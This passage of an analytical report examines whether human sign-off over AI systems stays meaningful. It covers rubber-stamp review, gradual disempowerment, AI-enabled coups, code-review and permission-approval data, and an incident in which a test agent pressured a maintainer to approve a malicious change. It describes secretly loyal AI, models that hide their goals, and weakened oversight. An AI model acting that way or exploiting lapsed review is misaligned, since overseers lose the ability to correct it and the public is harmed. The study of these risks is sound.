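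The director does have some protection in this model. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the principal can verify once she has it, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. A principal who knows nothing about the projects can still refuse to sign until the agent produces hard evidence that the proposed project is not disastrous. The director could demand the specialist's letter itself before she signs any refusal for chronic pain. This works only if she knows what to demand and the system cannot fabricate it.

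The system then drafts the reasons. A caseworker who writes a refusal sometimes finds that the reasons don't hold up and changes the decision, but the director receives reasons that already fit the recommendation. She can approve it with a click, while to reject it she must work out what is wrong and often write a replacement. Her override rate, the share of recommendations she changes or rejects, will probably be low even if she is conscientious.

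Finally, the system carries out the result, including any instruction to do something different. Suppose the director writes, "Be more generous with chronic pain." *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes how experienced people misjudge what a less experienced worker knows and leave too much out of their instructions. The AI agents must decide what "generous" means, which claims it covers, and whether it outweighs their budget target. When caseworkers carried out such orders, some would have come back with questions or complained that nothing had changed. If AI agents also write the report on how the new policy is going, the director may never learn what they did with her instruction.

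### How far instructions can move a system

Even clear instructions may not be enough if the vendor has already fixed the system's leanings. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, tested how far business pressure could shift AI models' recommendations. The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations an organisation can get from a system without retraining it. Vendors restrict that range through alignment training, which moves a model towards values such as safety and honesty.

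Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options. In one, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and can keep producing while monitoring the levels or halt production to find the source. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times with no added context and 50 times under each of three pressures: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis, and competition from rivals. Park counted a reversal when a model chose the cautious option in at least half of its answers without added context but in fewer than half under pressure.

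The four models were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and two versions of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model, one before and one after alignment training.

| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured the cautious option by default | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama after alignment | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
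| Claude | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

Reversals depended heavily on the subject of the dilemma. Neither commercial model ever reversed on physical safety or honesty. On the welfare of third parties, GPT reversed in 78 per cent of cases and Claude in 11 per cent, so a company that switched vendors could get different advice without changing its policies.

Park explains the rigidity with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If a model picks the favoured option with probability p, moving it to even odds requires a shift of at least ½ ln(0.5/p) + ½ ln(0.5/(1 − p)). This minimum is 0.51 when p is 0.9 and 1.61 when p is 0.99, so a strong default is much harder to overturn than a mild one.

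The 67 per cent figure exaggerates how flexible the unaligned model was. In the dilemmas that counted, it initially chose the cautious option only 58 per cent of the time, and a fall to 43 per cent was enough to produce most of its reversals. GPT moved further on average, from 100 to 74 per cent, but had much further to fall before its choices reversed. The pressures were also short and simple. In the crisis version, the model read that bankruptcy was likely within months and was then asked what to do. A real company could write pages of policy, and the study does not show that these would fail to change a model's choices. All four models were small and well behind the best systems of late 2026.

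In a second experiment, the two Llama versions ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability by priority in eight business decisions, 50 times each. Shareholders came first in 69 per cent of the rankings before alignment training and 28 per cent afterwards, while customers rose from 8 to 42 per cent. The overall inequality of the rankings barely changed, so the training had changed which interests the model favoured.

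These results concern recommendations, which a manager can always ignore, but they matter more in an institution where the manager sees little else. Park uses the term "stacked delegation" for cases where an organisation delegates to a system whose limits another company sets. The director of the benefits agency might then sign decisions that reflect priorities she never chose and cannot change by instruction, and the vendor could alter those priorities in a routine update. Such limits on a manager's authority can also benefit the public, for example when a system refuses to keep a contaminated production line running.

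### Drift that nobody intends

Real authority can move to AI systems without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people for two reasons: people steer them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and institutions need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces people, institutions need them less, and their votes and purchases then have less force. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less.

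In government, they expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and what existing law means. AI systems would also implement much of the law, and anyone reviewing their work might need more AI. Humans would remain sovereign in name. Each system could follow its instructions correctly, in which case an audit for malfunctions would find none.

Competition drives much of this. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and states that insist on close human oversight to lose ground to those that don't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, adds that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Suppose the benefits agency has two regional directors. One reads the files and has a four-month backlog, while the other signs batches and has none. The ministry promotes the second and asks the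 first to explain the delay, which rewards signing without reading even though nobody at the ministry has decided that humans should stop deciding claims.

Park also conjectures that managers may prefer to hand over the decisions they argue about most, since a system with fixed leanings ends the argument. If so, the most contested decisions would go to the AI system early, and managers would lose practice at settling them.

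*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, so an agency could drift a long way and still recover. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) simulated disempowerment and found that formal rights to contest AI decisions, combined with rules that direct attention to high-impact problems, delayed the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. Those dates depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they are more an illustration of the argument than a forecast.

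A more basic objection is that people will fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that these scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The history of the British monarchy supports the objection. Parliament won its supremacy through a civil war, the execution of Charles I and the overthrow of James II, and those conflicts produced the powerless queen whom Bagehot described in the 1860s.

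But resistance depends on people noticing the loss. In a UK survey experiment, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Government*) gave people short descriptions of AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Both fell sharply when the descriptions stressed that officials could not understand the system, that they could no longer do without it, or that citizens could not challenge it. The cases were hypothetical, and people who express unhappiness in a survey may not go on to protest. Still, the results suggest that Jedlička's objection is strong against drift that happens in the open but weaker against drift behind a facade, because the public then hears mostly about efficiency.

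### Deliberate use by operators

Operators can also deliberately use an AI system to rule. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the fullest account of this danger, covers an extreme case in which a small group uses AI more capable than the best human experts to seize a state. It distinguishes two kinds of AI loyalty. An AI workforce with a singular loyalty obeys one leader above everything else, and may do so openly. A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the law or the institution while advancing someone else's interests.

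The effect on an office-holder's authority depends on whom the AI agents are loyal to. If the benefits agency's agents were loyal only to the director, she would have more real authority than any director before her, and no facade would exist. The danger would be that nobody could restrain her. If the agents were secretly loyal to an executive at the supplier, she would sign that executive's decisions, believing they were the agency's own.

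Both kinds of loyalty remove a check that human staff provide. Forethought observes that even dictators need other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse or tell outsiders. An official who wanted the old caseworkers to turn down valid claims would have had to tell hundreds of them, and one might have called a journalist. With AI agents, the official may need only one cooperative engineer.

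The simplest secret loyalty is an added instruction that the director never sees, though anyone with access to the system's configuration could read it. Developers could also train a loyalty into the model itself, which would leave no instruction to find. Forethought notes that researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their real goals until they can act on them, and warns that a compromised system could pass its loyalty on to successors it helps to build. Detection would be hardest where the developer has a large technical lead over those who inspect its work. Most of this evidence consists of scenarios and laboratory demonstrations, and is of little use for estimating how often anyone will try to create a secret loyalty.

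Aghion and Tirole's model helps explain why operators with their own aims would keep the director uninformed. Let e be the probability that the agent identifies a good project on its own, and β the share of its best payoff that it gets when the principal's favourite project goes ahead. The agent gains by helping the principal investigate only if β is greater than e. When a system is poor, e is low, so its operators may benefit from the director's help in finding a good answer. When e reaches 1, they no longer need her help, and anything she learns can only leave them worse off unless their interests match hers completely. The operators of an excellent system therefore have the most reason to send her a reassuring summary.

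Drift can also make deliberate use easier. If an agency has drifted into signing whatever the system drafts, anyone who later gains control of the system's settings wouldn't have to defeat the director's oversight, because it would already have lapsed for innocent reasons.

### The power to dismiss

One could reply that the director still rules because she can get rid of the system. Shareholders don't run companies day to day, but a board that can fire the chief executive is more than a facade. Aghion and Tirole call a version of this contingent delegation. The agent acts without asking, and the principal steps in afterwards if the loss is large enough to justify the trouble. Their examples include impeaching a president and taking over a company. They also describe bosses who know what a subordinate is doing but don't interfere in small matters, in order to build a reputation for restraint.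 Such a boss may rarely overrule anyone and still have real authority.

The worked example shows how much the threat of dismissal depends on the alternatives. Suppose the director discovers that α has fallen to 0.5. If she keeps the system and checks more, her payoff after subtracting her effort is 0.625. If she brings back caseworkers who perform like the mediocre system in the table, it is about 0.60, so she would keep the system even though she knows what is wrong with it. If the caseworkers have gone and the only alternative is to do everything herself, that alternative gives her 0.5, and she would keep the system at any α above zero.

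If a rival supplier offered an equally capable system with α at 0.9, she would get 0.905. She should then switch unless the cost of switching exceeded 0.28, so the present supplier would have a good reason to keep α high. The right to dismiss the agent therefore constrains it only to the extent that she has a good alternative.

Wuttke and colleagues name three properties of AI in government: whether officials can assess its decisions, whether they can still do without it, and whether anyone can challenge the results. The director needs to be able to assess the AI's decisions to know when to act, and she can act only if her agency can still do without it. Dependence tends to grow over time because an agency that replaces its experts loses their skill. The director may also lack the legal power to end the contract. If the finance minister and the supplier can decide whether to renew it regardless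 of what she wants, they form a decisive coalition that excludes her.

The objection holds if the director has her own source of information about how the system performs, an acceptable replacement for it, and the power to switch to that replacement. An agency that runs two independent systems and keeps a working team of caseworkers might meet all three conditions even if its director decides no claims. An agency with one supplier and no caseworkers meets none of them, even if its contract lets it cancel at thirty days' notice.

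Even a credible power of dismissal can be used on the wrong person or fail to fix the problem. Wilson could dismiss anyone in his administration, and he dismissed Lansing, who had asked whether Wilson could govern. In cases of drift, a replacement model that learns from the same old files may refuse the same claims.

### How far the comparison with sick leaders holds

The director of an AI-run agency resembles Wilson in that others choose what reaches her and word what goes out in her name, and she relies on them to learn whether she is still in charge. An office-holder who is healthy but cannot understand, question or change the decisions presented for approval is functionally incapacitated, and the effect on a claimant is much the same as if she had had a stroke.

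The cause is different, though, so it needs a different remedy. A healthy successor could have governed in Wilson's place, but functional incapacity comes from the job. The next director will have the same 3,000 letters and the same summaries, and will probably be no better at questioning them. Still, the condition is easier to reverse than a stroke. With fewer cases, more time and her own source of evidence, the same director might regain her authority within months.

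Functional incapacity also has no single starting date, whereas Wilson's stroke happened on a particular morning and Lansing raised his question the next day. The incapacity can grow with each new version of the system, and the director may still be able to control housing claims long after she has lost control of medical ones. No doctor can diagnose it by examining her, and she would convince a visiting senator of her fitness more easily than Wilson did.

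Unsigned bills and neglected business gave Wilson's critics a further clue. An AI system would not leave this clue, because it can keep up with the paperwork. The benefits agency would send its letters on time and might report its best year ever, so its director would look unusually energetic to outsiders.

The largest difference is that there would be fewer witnesses. The people around Wilson's sickbed left notes and memoirs. Any of them could have talked at the time, and a committee could have put them under oath. If AI agents do the work of an inner circle, perhaps two or three engineers know how the system reaches its decisions. Under drift, possibly nobody does. Kulveit and colleagues stress that human officials have always been able to question or refuse orders. The agency would lose that restraint too.

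AI systems can leave detailed records, such as logs of every file they opened and every draft they wrote. These may be more complete than anything Grayson wrote down, but the operators usually control what is logged and how long it is kept. A system's own explanation of a decision is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it may be plausible yet have little to do with what determined the result.

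If the operators hand over the version of the agency's system that decided the claims, an investigator can ask it the same question fifty times, changing one fact each time, to see what alters its answer. Wilson's senators could not have questioned Tumulty this way, but Park did something close to it with AI models.

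## What records and experiments show about human sign-off

The imaginary benefits director checks less as her AI system improves and her workload grows. Few public agencies publish enough about their reviewers to show whether real people do the same. Software companies have better records because their tools log who approved a change and whether they commented on it. Most of the recent evidence therefore comes from programmers, though an older case from Poland shows how a reviewer's choices can narrow before any review begins.

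### Profiling in Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. Staff interviewed the applicant at a computer. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, the system scored each entry from 0 to 8 and used the scores to assign the profile.

According to an article from HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, the interview questions sounded open-ended, but the software accepted only fixed answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22. If an applicant's real obstacle was not on the list, the clerk had to choose another, and the system then correctly calculated the profile from a wrong answer. A colleague who checked the profile against the recorded answers would have found no error.

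Accounts differ on whether the system or the caseworkers made the decisions. GISWatch describes an automated system that allocated assistance, while *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes one that advised caseworkers. Both may be right about different offices, since the HIIG article concludes that the degree of automation depended above all on how staff used the system. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur also trace decisions that people made behind the scenes while developing the algorithm, which no caseworker could have reversed by changing one person's profile.

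Poland's constitutional court criticised the lack of any legal framework for requesting a different profile. The only provision it found let a job centre redo a profile if the person's situation changed while the centre was carrying out their action plan. Someone whose first profile was wrong but whose situation had not changed had no clear way to use it. The court also objected that applicants learned only during the interview what information the job centre considered relevant. Poland withdrew the system after the ruling.

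If few profiles were changed in a system like this, that would be weak evidence that the profiles were right, because the people with the best reason to object could hardly do so.

### More code than people can read

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-authored.

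Review changed as follows over the same period.

| Share of pull requests | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by any human | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a human who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a human without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers were paying about as much attention as before, but spreading it over far more code.

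The quality figures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. One explanation is that the AI reviewers caught what the human reviewers used to catch. Another is that silent approvals never caught much, so the company lost little when it dropped some of them. Any damage may also take longer to appear. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain, and that the company may have applied its AI label to safer changes. They treat the results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is probably right. Reverts also depend on someone noticing that a change was bad. Programmers usually notice when a website crashes, but an institution may not notice that it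 has wrongly refused a benefit claim, because nothing stops working.

Two other figures complicate the picture of reviewers waving everything through. Among changes by the same author in the same month, and allowing for size, AI-authored ones drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review. And the share of all pull requests that developers eventually merged slipped from 91 to 85 per cent. Someone who watched only that last number might conclude that review had become stricter, when the share of changes that got a written human comment had almost halved. (Pull requests can also fail because their own authors abandon them.)

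This was a single company that was keen on AI and set no limit on its engineers' spending on the tools, but open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations that develop AI software in public, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. Human reviewers still looked at about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but their comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46 per cent of the earlier level for those changes, and to 36 per cent for changes with traceable AI use.

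Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183 per cent. With nearly three times as much code and less than half as many comments per line, the total number of comments would be close to where it started. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with pooled averages, but it agrees with the flat number of commented reviews at the company.

Review was weakest for accounts that use automation to submit very large numbers of changes. Bodkin and colleagues found 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. The share of their changes reviewed by a human fell from about 50 per cent to below 30 per cent, or to about 40 per cent when counting only repositories that were active throughout. Only 3 to 7 per cent of these changes received a comment on a specific line.

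*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found even less review. Most pull requests that people had written with AI closed without explicit review, and those from people with little or no ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. For code written without AI, people with little or no ownership got more scrutiny, as one would expect. Bodkin and colleagues probably found higher review rates partly because they counted only merged changes and, apart from automated accounts, only regular contributors.

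Evidence about the AI companies themselves is mostly anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They found no leading AI company that publishes figures on how well its staff understand what their agents produce.

### Approving an agent's requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask developers for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. Users who approve almost every command are evidently still willing to refuse the agent. But most commands are routine, while plans involve choices that users may have opinions about, so even careful users would reject more plans than commands.

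The 97 per cent approval rate covers only requests that reached a reviewer, so an investigator cannot use it to assess decisions that never did. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks fully off.

To see whether people were catching dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. This was a seeded error, a known mistake placed among real cases to test the reviewer.

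The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. They refused about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after answering fifty or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because testers who answered that many requests may have been hastier to begin with. A separate AI classifier, which Anthropic sells as part of the product, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

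The testers in this experiment missed most of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, which counts against the common argument that a weak human check is still worth adding to a strong automated one because people and machines make different mistakes. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers had refused only six of those. Adding a tester as a second check would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. People who saw only the doubtful cases might have done better, but the experiment did not test this.

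Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the classifier. The testers were also not guarding their own code, and a developer with a real project to lose might have been more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated and the command was plainly dangerous, which should have made it easier to catch. A wrong medical assessment in a well-written letter would be much harder to spot.

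Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those under the classifier. An AI model graded the sessions, and users were not randomly assigned to the two modes.

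In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans. Users who had been in the loop, approving each command, are now on the loop, supervising. Because the company announced the change and lets users switch back, this is acknowledged delegation rather than a facade. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is sensible if people pay more attention when the stakes are high and requests are rare, but the experiment tested neither condition.

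Some evidence suggests that people supervise agents better when they choose when to step in. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer steps than beginners but interrupted the agent more often. The experienced users may have been the more attentive group, even though a log of approvals would make them look absent. However, interrupting more often does not establish that they interrupted at the right times.

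### What helps people catch errors

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) cites several experiments in which people often accepted an AI's incorrect recommendations, and explaining the recommendations did not reliably help. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that each satisfactory result makes people rely on a system a little more, while serious failures are too rare to counter this. Their paper offers no new data on this, but the drop from 17 to 5 per cent among Anthropic's testers is what one would expect if they are right.

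Reviewers may also lose the skills they need for review. In randomised experiments in 2026, Shen and Tamkin had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Bodkin and colleagues report that those who used AI were not significantly faster on average, and that they were worse at understanding the concepts and at reading and debugging code, which are skills needed to review an AI system's code. The participants were learning something new, so the result applies more clearly to the next generation of reviewers than to experts who learned to program before AI.

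Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more and deferred to it less. This is mildly encouraging for sign-off, since a signature is supposed to make someone accountable. But feeling accountable cannot give the benefits director more time for each letter, and it might only make her more anxious about signing.

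### A refusal that worked

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent with internet access proposed a harmful change to a public software project and tried to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) credits human review with helping to prevent harm, but adds that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

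The maintainer had help from a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, who had looked at the proposal and warned the maintainer first, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The student began to doubt this judgement when what looked like two other users argued back. The student then ran the code in an isolated environment, evaluated it with the help of an AI model, and confirmed that it was malicious.

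The maintainer, whose approval the project required, could therefore enforce a refusal and had a source of information that the agent did not control. The student supplied what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the maintainer could verify, while the agent had offered only assurances. The humans also had help from AI, so independence from the agent under review seems to have mattered more than working unaided.

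The benefits director has few of these advantages. The maintainer was judging one proposal from a stranger, while she has to judge three thousand letters from a system her own agency bought and has praised in its annual reports. The project was also public, so a student with no official role could read the proposed change. Benefit files are rightly confidential, so an agency that wants the same protection has to appoint an outsider to review them.

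This is also only one refusal. AISI searched all 122 runs of its test and found no evidence of real-world harm, so it is unlikely to have missed a maintainer who approved a change in those runs. Nobody has a comparable record for the changes that agents propose every day outside tests.

### What an override rate leaves open

An override rate close to zero, often cited as proof that a human reviewer is a rubber stamp, can also mean that the system makes few errors. If the reviewer never rejects a correct recommendation, the override rate is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer catches, and an outsider usually cannot see those two figures separately.

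Suppose the director sends back 30 of her 3,000 letters every day, an override rate of 1 per cent.

| Letters the system gets wrong | Share of errors the director catches | Letters she sends back | Wrong letters that go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (1%) | 100% | 30 | 0 |
| 150 (5%) | 20% | 30 | 120 |
| 300 (10%) | 10% | 30 | 270 |

The agency's statistics would be the same whether she reviewed an excellent system perfectly, as in the first row, or missed nine errors in ten, as in the last. She could also reach the same 1 per cent by returning every hundredth letter unread, which would catch almost nothing and delay some correct decisions.

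Changes in the override rate over time are just as ambiguous. If a new version of the system makes half as many errors and the director's attention stays the same, her override rate halves, and she looks more like a rubber stamp even though claimants are safer. If the system gets worse and she keeps catching the same small share of its errors, her override rate rises and she looks more vigilant. Distinguishing a change in the system from a change in her attention requires a way to identify wrong letters that doesn't rely on either the director or the system. For example, independent caseworkers could decide a random sample of cases from scratch.

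Speed is somewhat more informative, at least at the extreme. Nobody can read a medical file in five seconds, so a five-second approval is good evidence that the signer did not read the file. It is not evidence that the decision was wrong, and the division of labour may have been sensible. A colleague may have already read the file, or the signer may have approved a simple case quickly in order to spend an hour on a hard one. The spread of approval times matters more than the average, which hides these differences. A director who spends five seconds on most letters and forty minutes on a few is working differently from one who spends eight seconds on every letter.

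Both measures also cover only the last step. Under acknowledged delegation, a director who sets the rules for chronic pain claims may find almost nothing to override in the resulting letters because she has already made the decisions that mattered. Claude Code users who reject two plans in five and then approve nearly every command could be exercising control in this way, since they have less reason to dispute a command that carries out an agreed plan. An investigator would have to compare the agency's rules before and after the director's instructions and check that the letters had changed too.

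## Warning signs and their innocent explanations

People outside an institution rarely see decisions being made, but they may notice that nobody can reach the office-holder or that approvals have become very fast. Such signs can point to a facade, but they also occur where the office-holder is firmly in charge. The table pairs ten of them with records that would help an investigator tell the two cases apart. The director is the head of the imaginary benefits agency.

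| Sign | Around an incapacitated leader | Around an AI system | Innocent explanation | Record that would distinguish them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Family and doctors turn ministers away | Only the supplier's staff and AI agents brief the director | A full diary or a security rule | Log of requests to see her, with who refused each one and why |
| Replies only through intermediaries | An aide writes that the leader "feels" something | An AI assistant drafts and sends her messages | Most executives have help with letters | Drafts showing her own edits |
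| Cannot explain recent decisions | The leader has not heard of a major policy | She can repeat the summary but not say what would have changed the result | She delegated these cases and remembers the rules, not the files | Minutes of the meeting where she set the rules |
| Recommender writes the reasons | Courtiers propose a decree and justify it | The system drafts both the refusal and its grounds | Clerks often draft for judges and ministers | Notes she made before seeing the draft |
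| Missing alternatives | Ministers may ask only yes-or-no questions | The screen shows one option | The law allows only one outcome | List of discarded options, with who or what discarded them |
| Shrinking time per decision | Papers come back signed within minutes | Approvals take seconds | Simpler cases, or an earlier human reviewer | Approval times for each class of case, and the earlier reviewer's notes |
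| Falling override rate | The leader stops sending drafts back | She stops rejecting recommendations | The system has improved or learned her preferences | Independent decisions on a random sample |
| Widening scope of delegation | Aides who answered letters start choosing officials | A system bought for renewals starts deciding medical claims | A planned expansion after a good trial | Dated authorisations and the trial results behind them |
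| No unscheduled questions | Others read out the leader's letters | She takes written questions, and the system drafts the answers | Legal advice, or a dislike of interviews | Past refusals, and any unscripted appearances |
| Instructions without effect | Ministers wait for an aide to confirm an order | She changes a policy and the letters stay the same | A budget limit, or a change that takes months | Her dated instruction, the system's change history and later letters |

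Some of these records will exist only if the institution starts keeping them before anyone becomes suspicious. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers record their reasons for agreeing with a system as well as for disagreeing, and that someone audit a sample of the agreements. Kasneci and Kasneci want reviewers to give their reasons in their own words. But a director could easily have an AI assistant write hers, so the history of her edits may be better evidence than the finished text.

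The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found something close to the missing-alternatives sign in recruitment. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers it examined thought their software only supported decisions, because managers reviewed the scores and chose the candidates. In one case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator classes those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a human clicked the button. Such an employer could produce careful, genuine notes on every candidate it interviewed, so an investigator should ask for the notes on the people it turned away.

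An investigator who looks at approval times also needs to know what the reviewer checked. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control over AI from public sources, cites reports of officers spending as little as twenty seconds reviewing an AI targeting system's output before approving it, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. They neither examined nor understood how the system had classified the target, and even a much longer review could have the same defect.

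### Chief executives in name only

MacLellan (2023), in *CEO in name only*, collected several signs that executive recruiters use to spot a chief executive who holds the title without the power. Heather O'Keefe of the recruitment firm Egon Zehnder says the clearest sign is that people take their questions to someone else. Another is that the team plainly does not follow clear directions, which suggests either a problem with the team or a rival source of instructions. It is also a bad sign if the board does not return a new leader's calls. Jason Baumgarten of Spencer Stuart, another recruitment firm, adds that a board that keeps delaying a decision, such as whether to endorse the chief executive's choice of finance chief, may be waiting to replace the chief executive.

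MacLellan's main example is Linda Yaccarino, then chief executive of X. During an on-stage interview, she seemed to be hearing for the first time about a subscription plan that Elon Musk, the company's owner, had proposed. An X executive called the suggestion that she was not running the company "extremely sexist and biased". O'Keefe thinks such situations usually come from human nature rather than ill intent, as when a founder hands over the title but cannot let go of the job. Investors who put a billion dollars into a private company may also be fully entitled to send a plan back.

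These signs are useful because the office-holder can see them herself. The benefits director, who believes she is in charge, could ask where her caseworkers take their questions. It is fine for them to ask the supplier how to reset a password, but if they ask it whether a missing medical record justifies a refusal, the supplier is making policy.

*The CEO's Hidden Helper* (2026), from Korn Ferry, another recruitment and consulting firm, lists warning signs in how leaders reach decisions, including consensus without conflict, time pressure with no deadline, and advice that comes only from insiders. Korn Ferry notes that leaders showed these signs before AI, so the signs are better evidence of poor decision-making than of rule by a machine. A leader can also argue over a decision and still depend on a machine. The article opens with a chief executive who debates an acquisition past midnight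 and asks good questions about the target's finances, its reviews from employees and how shareholders would react, but an AI system supplies all the answers.

### Why trends say more than single readings

Nobody knows what a normal override rate is for a benefits agency, so one year's figure means little by itself. Comparing the agency with its own past removes some of the differences between institutions, such as how difficult their usual cases are. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026), Benjamin Boudreaux proposes tracking how often humans override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how far the AI's authority extends. He proposes watching trends because each decision to delegate may be sensible, but thousands of them can together leave no human really deciding anything.

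The three indicators are more useful together, because an innocent explanation for one may not fit the others. Suppose that over two years the agency's override rate falls from 6 to 1 per cent, and the time its staff spend on each letter from four minutes to forty seconds. A better system could explain both changes, but less plausibly if the agency has also moved it from housing renewals to contested medical claims, since harder cases should take longer and give reviewers more to dispute.

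Average review time can fall simply because the mix of cases has changed. If staff spend four minutes on each of 1,000 medical claims a day, and the agency adds 2,000 renewals that take thirty seconds each, the average falls to one minute and forty seconds, even though staff review medical claims the same way as before. The investigator therefore has to track each class of case separately.

The scope of delegation also matters because it affects how concentrated decision-making power is. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) represents an institution by its decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how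 many of their members are human. In the end state of their model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. An agency whose AI system settles housing claims is far from that state, but it gets closer if the same system also settles medical claims, fraud cases and appeals, even if the director's override rate stays the same.

Stable figures elsewhere in the statistics offer little reassurance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that "oversight saturation", in which AI agents act faster than their overseers can follow, can persist for a long time before any particular failure gets through. Complaints may not rise either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging an objection process by the number of cases it receives, because people may not know how to object or may fear the consequences. For example, a claimant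 who depends on the agency for next month's rent has reason not to complain.

### The veto that nobody uses

When asked how much public opinion influenced foreign policy, Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, could name only one occasion when it had forced the Office to change course, a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich (1937), in *Constitutional Government and Politics*, thought this answer missed most of the influence. Officials discussed almost every day how Parliament and the public would react to a move, and because they predicted the reaction correctly, they didn't have to reverse themselves. Public opinion could therefore shape policy without overruling anyone. Before the First World War, for example, the Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, hesitated to make Britain's position clear because he believed the cabinet would have to resign if it announced that it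 would fight Germany.

A subordinate who always predicts a superior's wishes leaves the superior nothing to overrule, so a veto that is never used may be fully effective. Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. An AI system trained on a benefits director's past decisions might give her this kind of control.

He puts it more cautiously, inferring influence where an observer can trace at least one reversal to a particular person or group. By that standard, a director who rejected refusals based on missing records, and then stopped seeing them in the drafts, has a better claim to authority than one who has never rejected anything.

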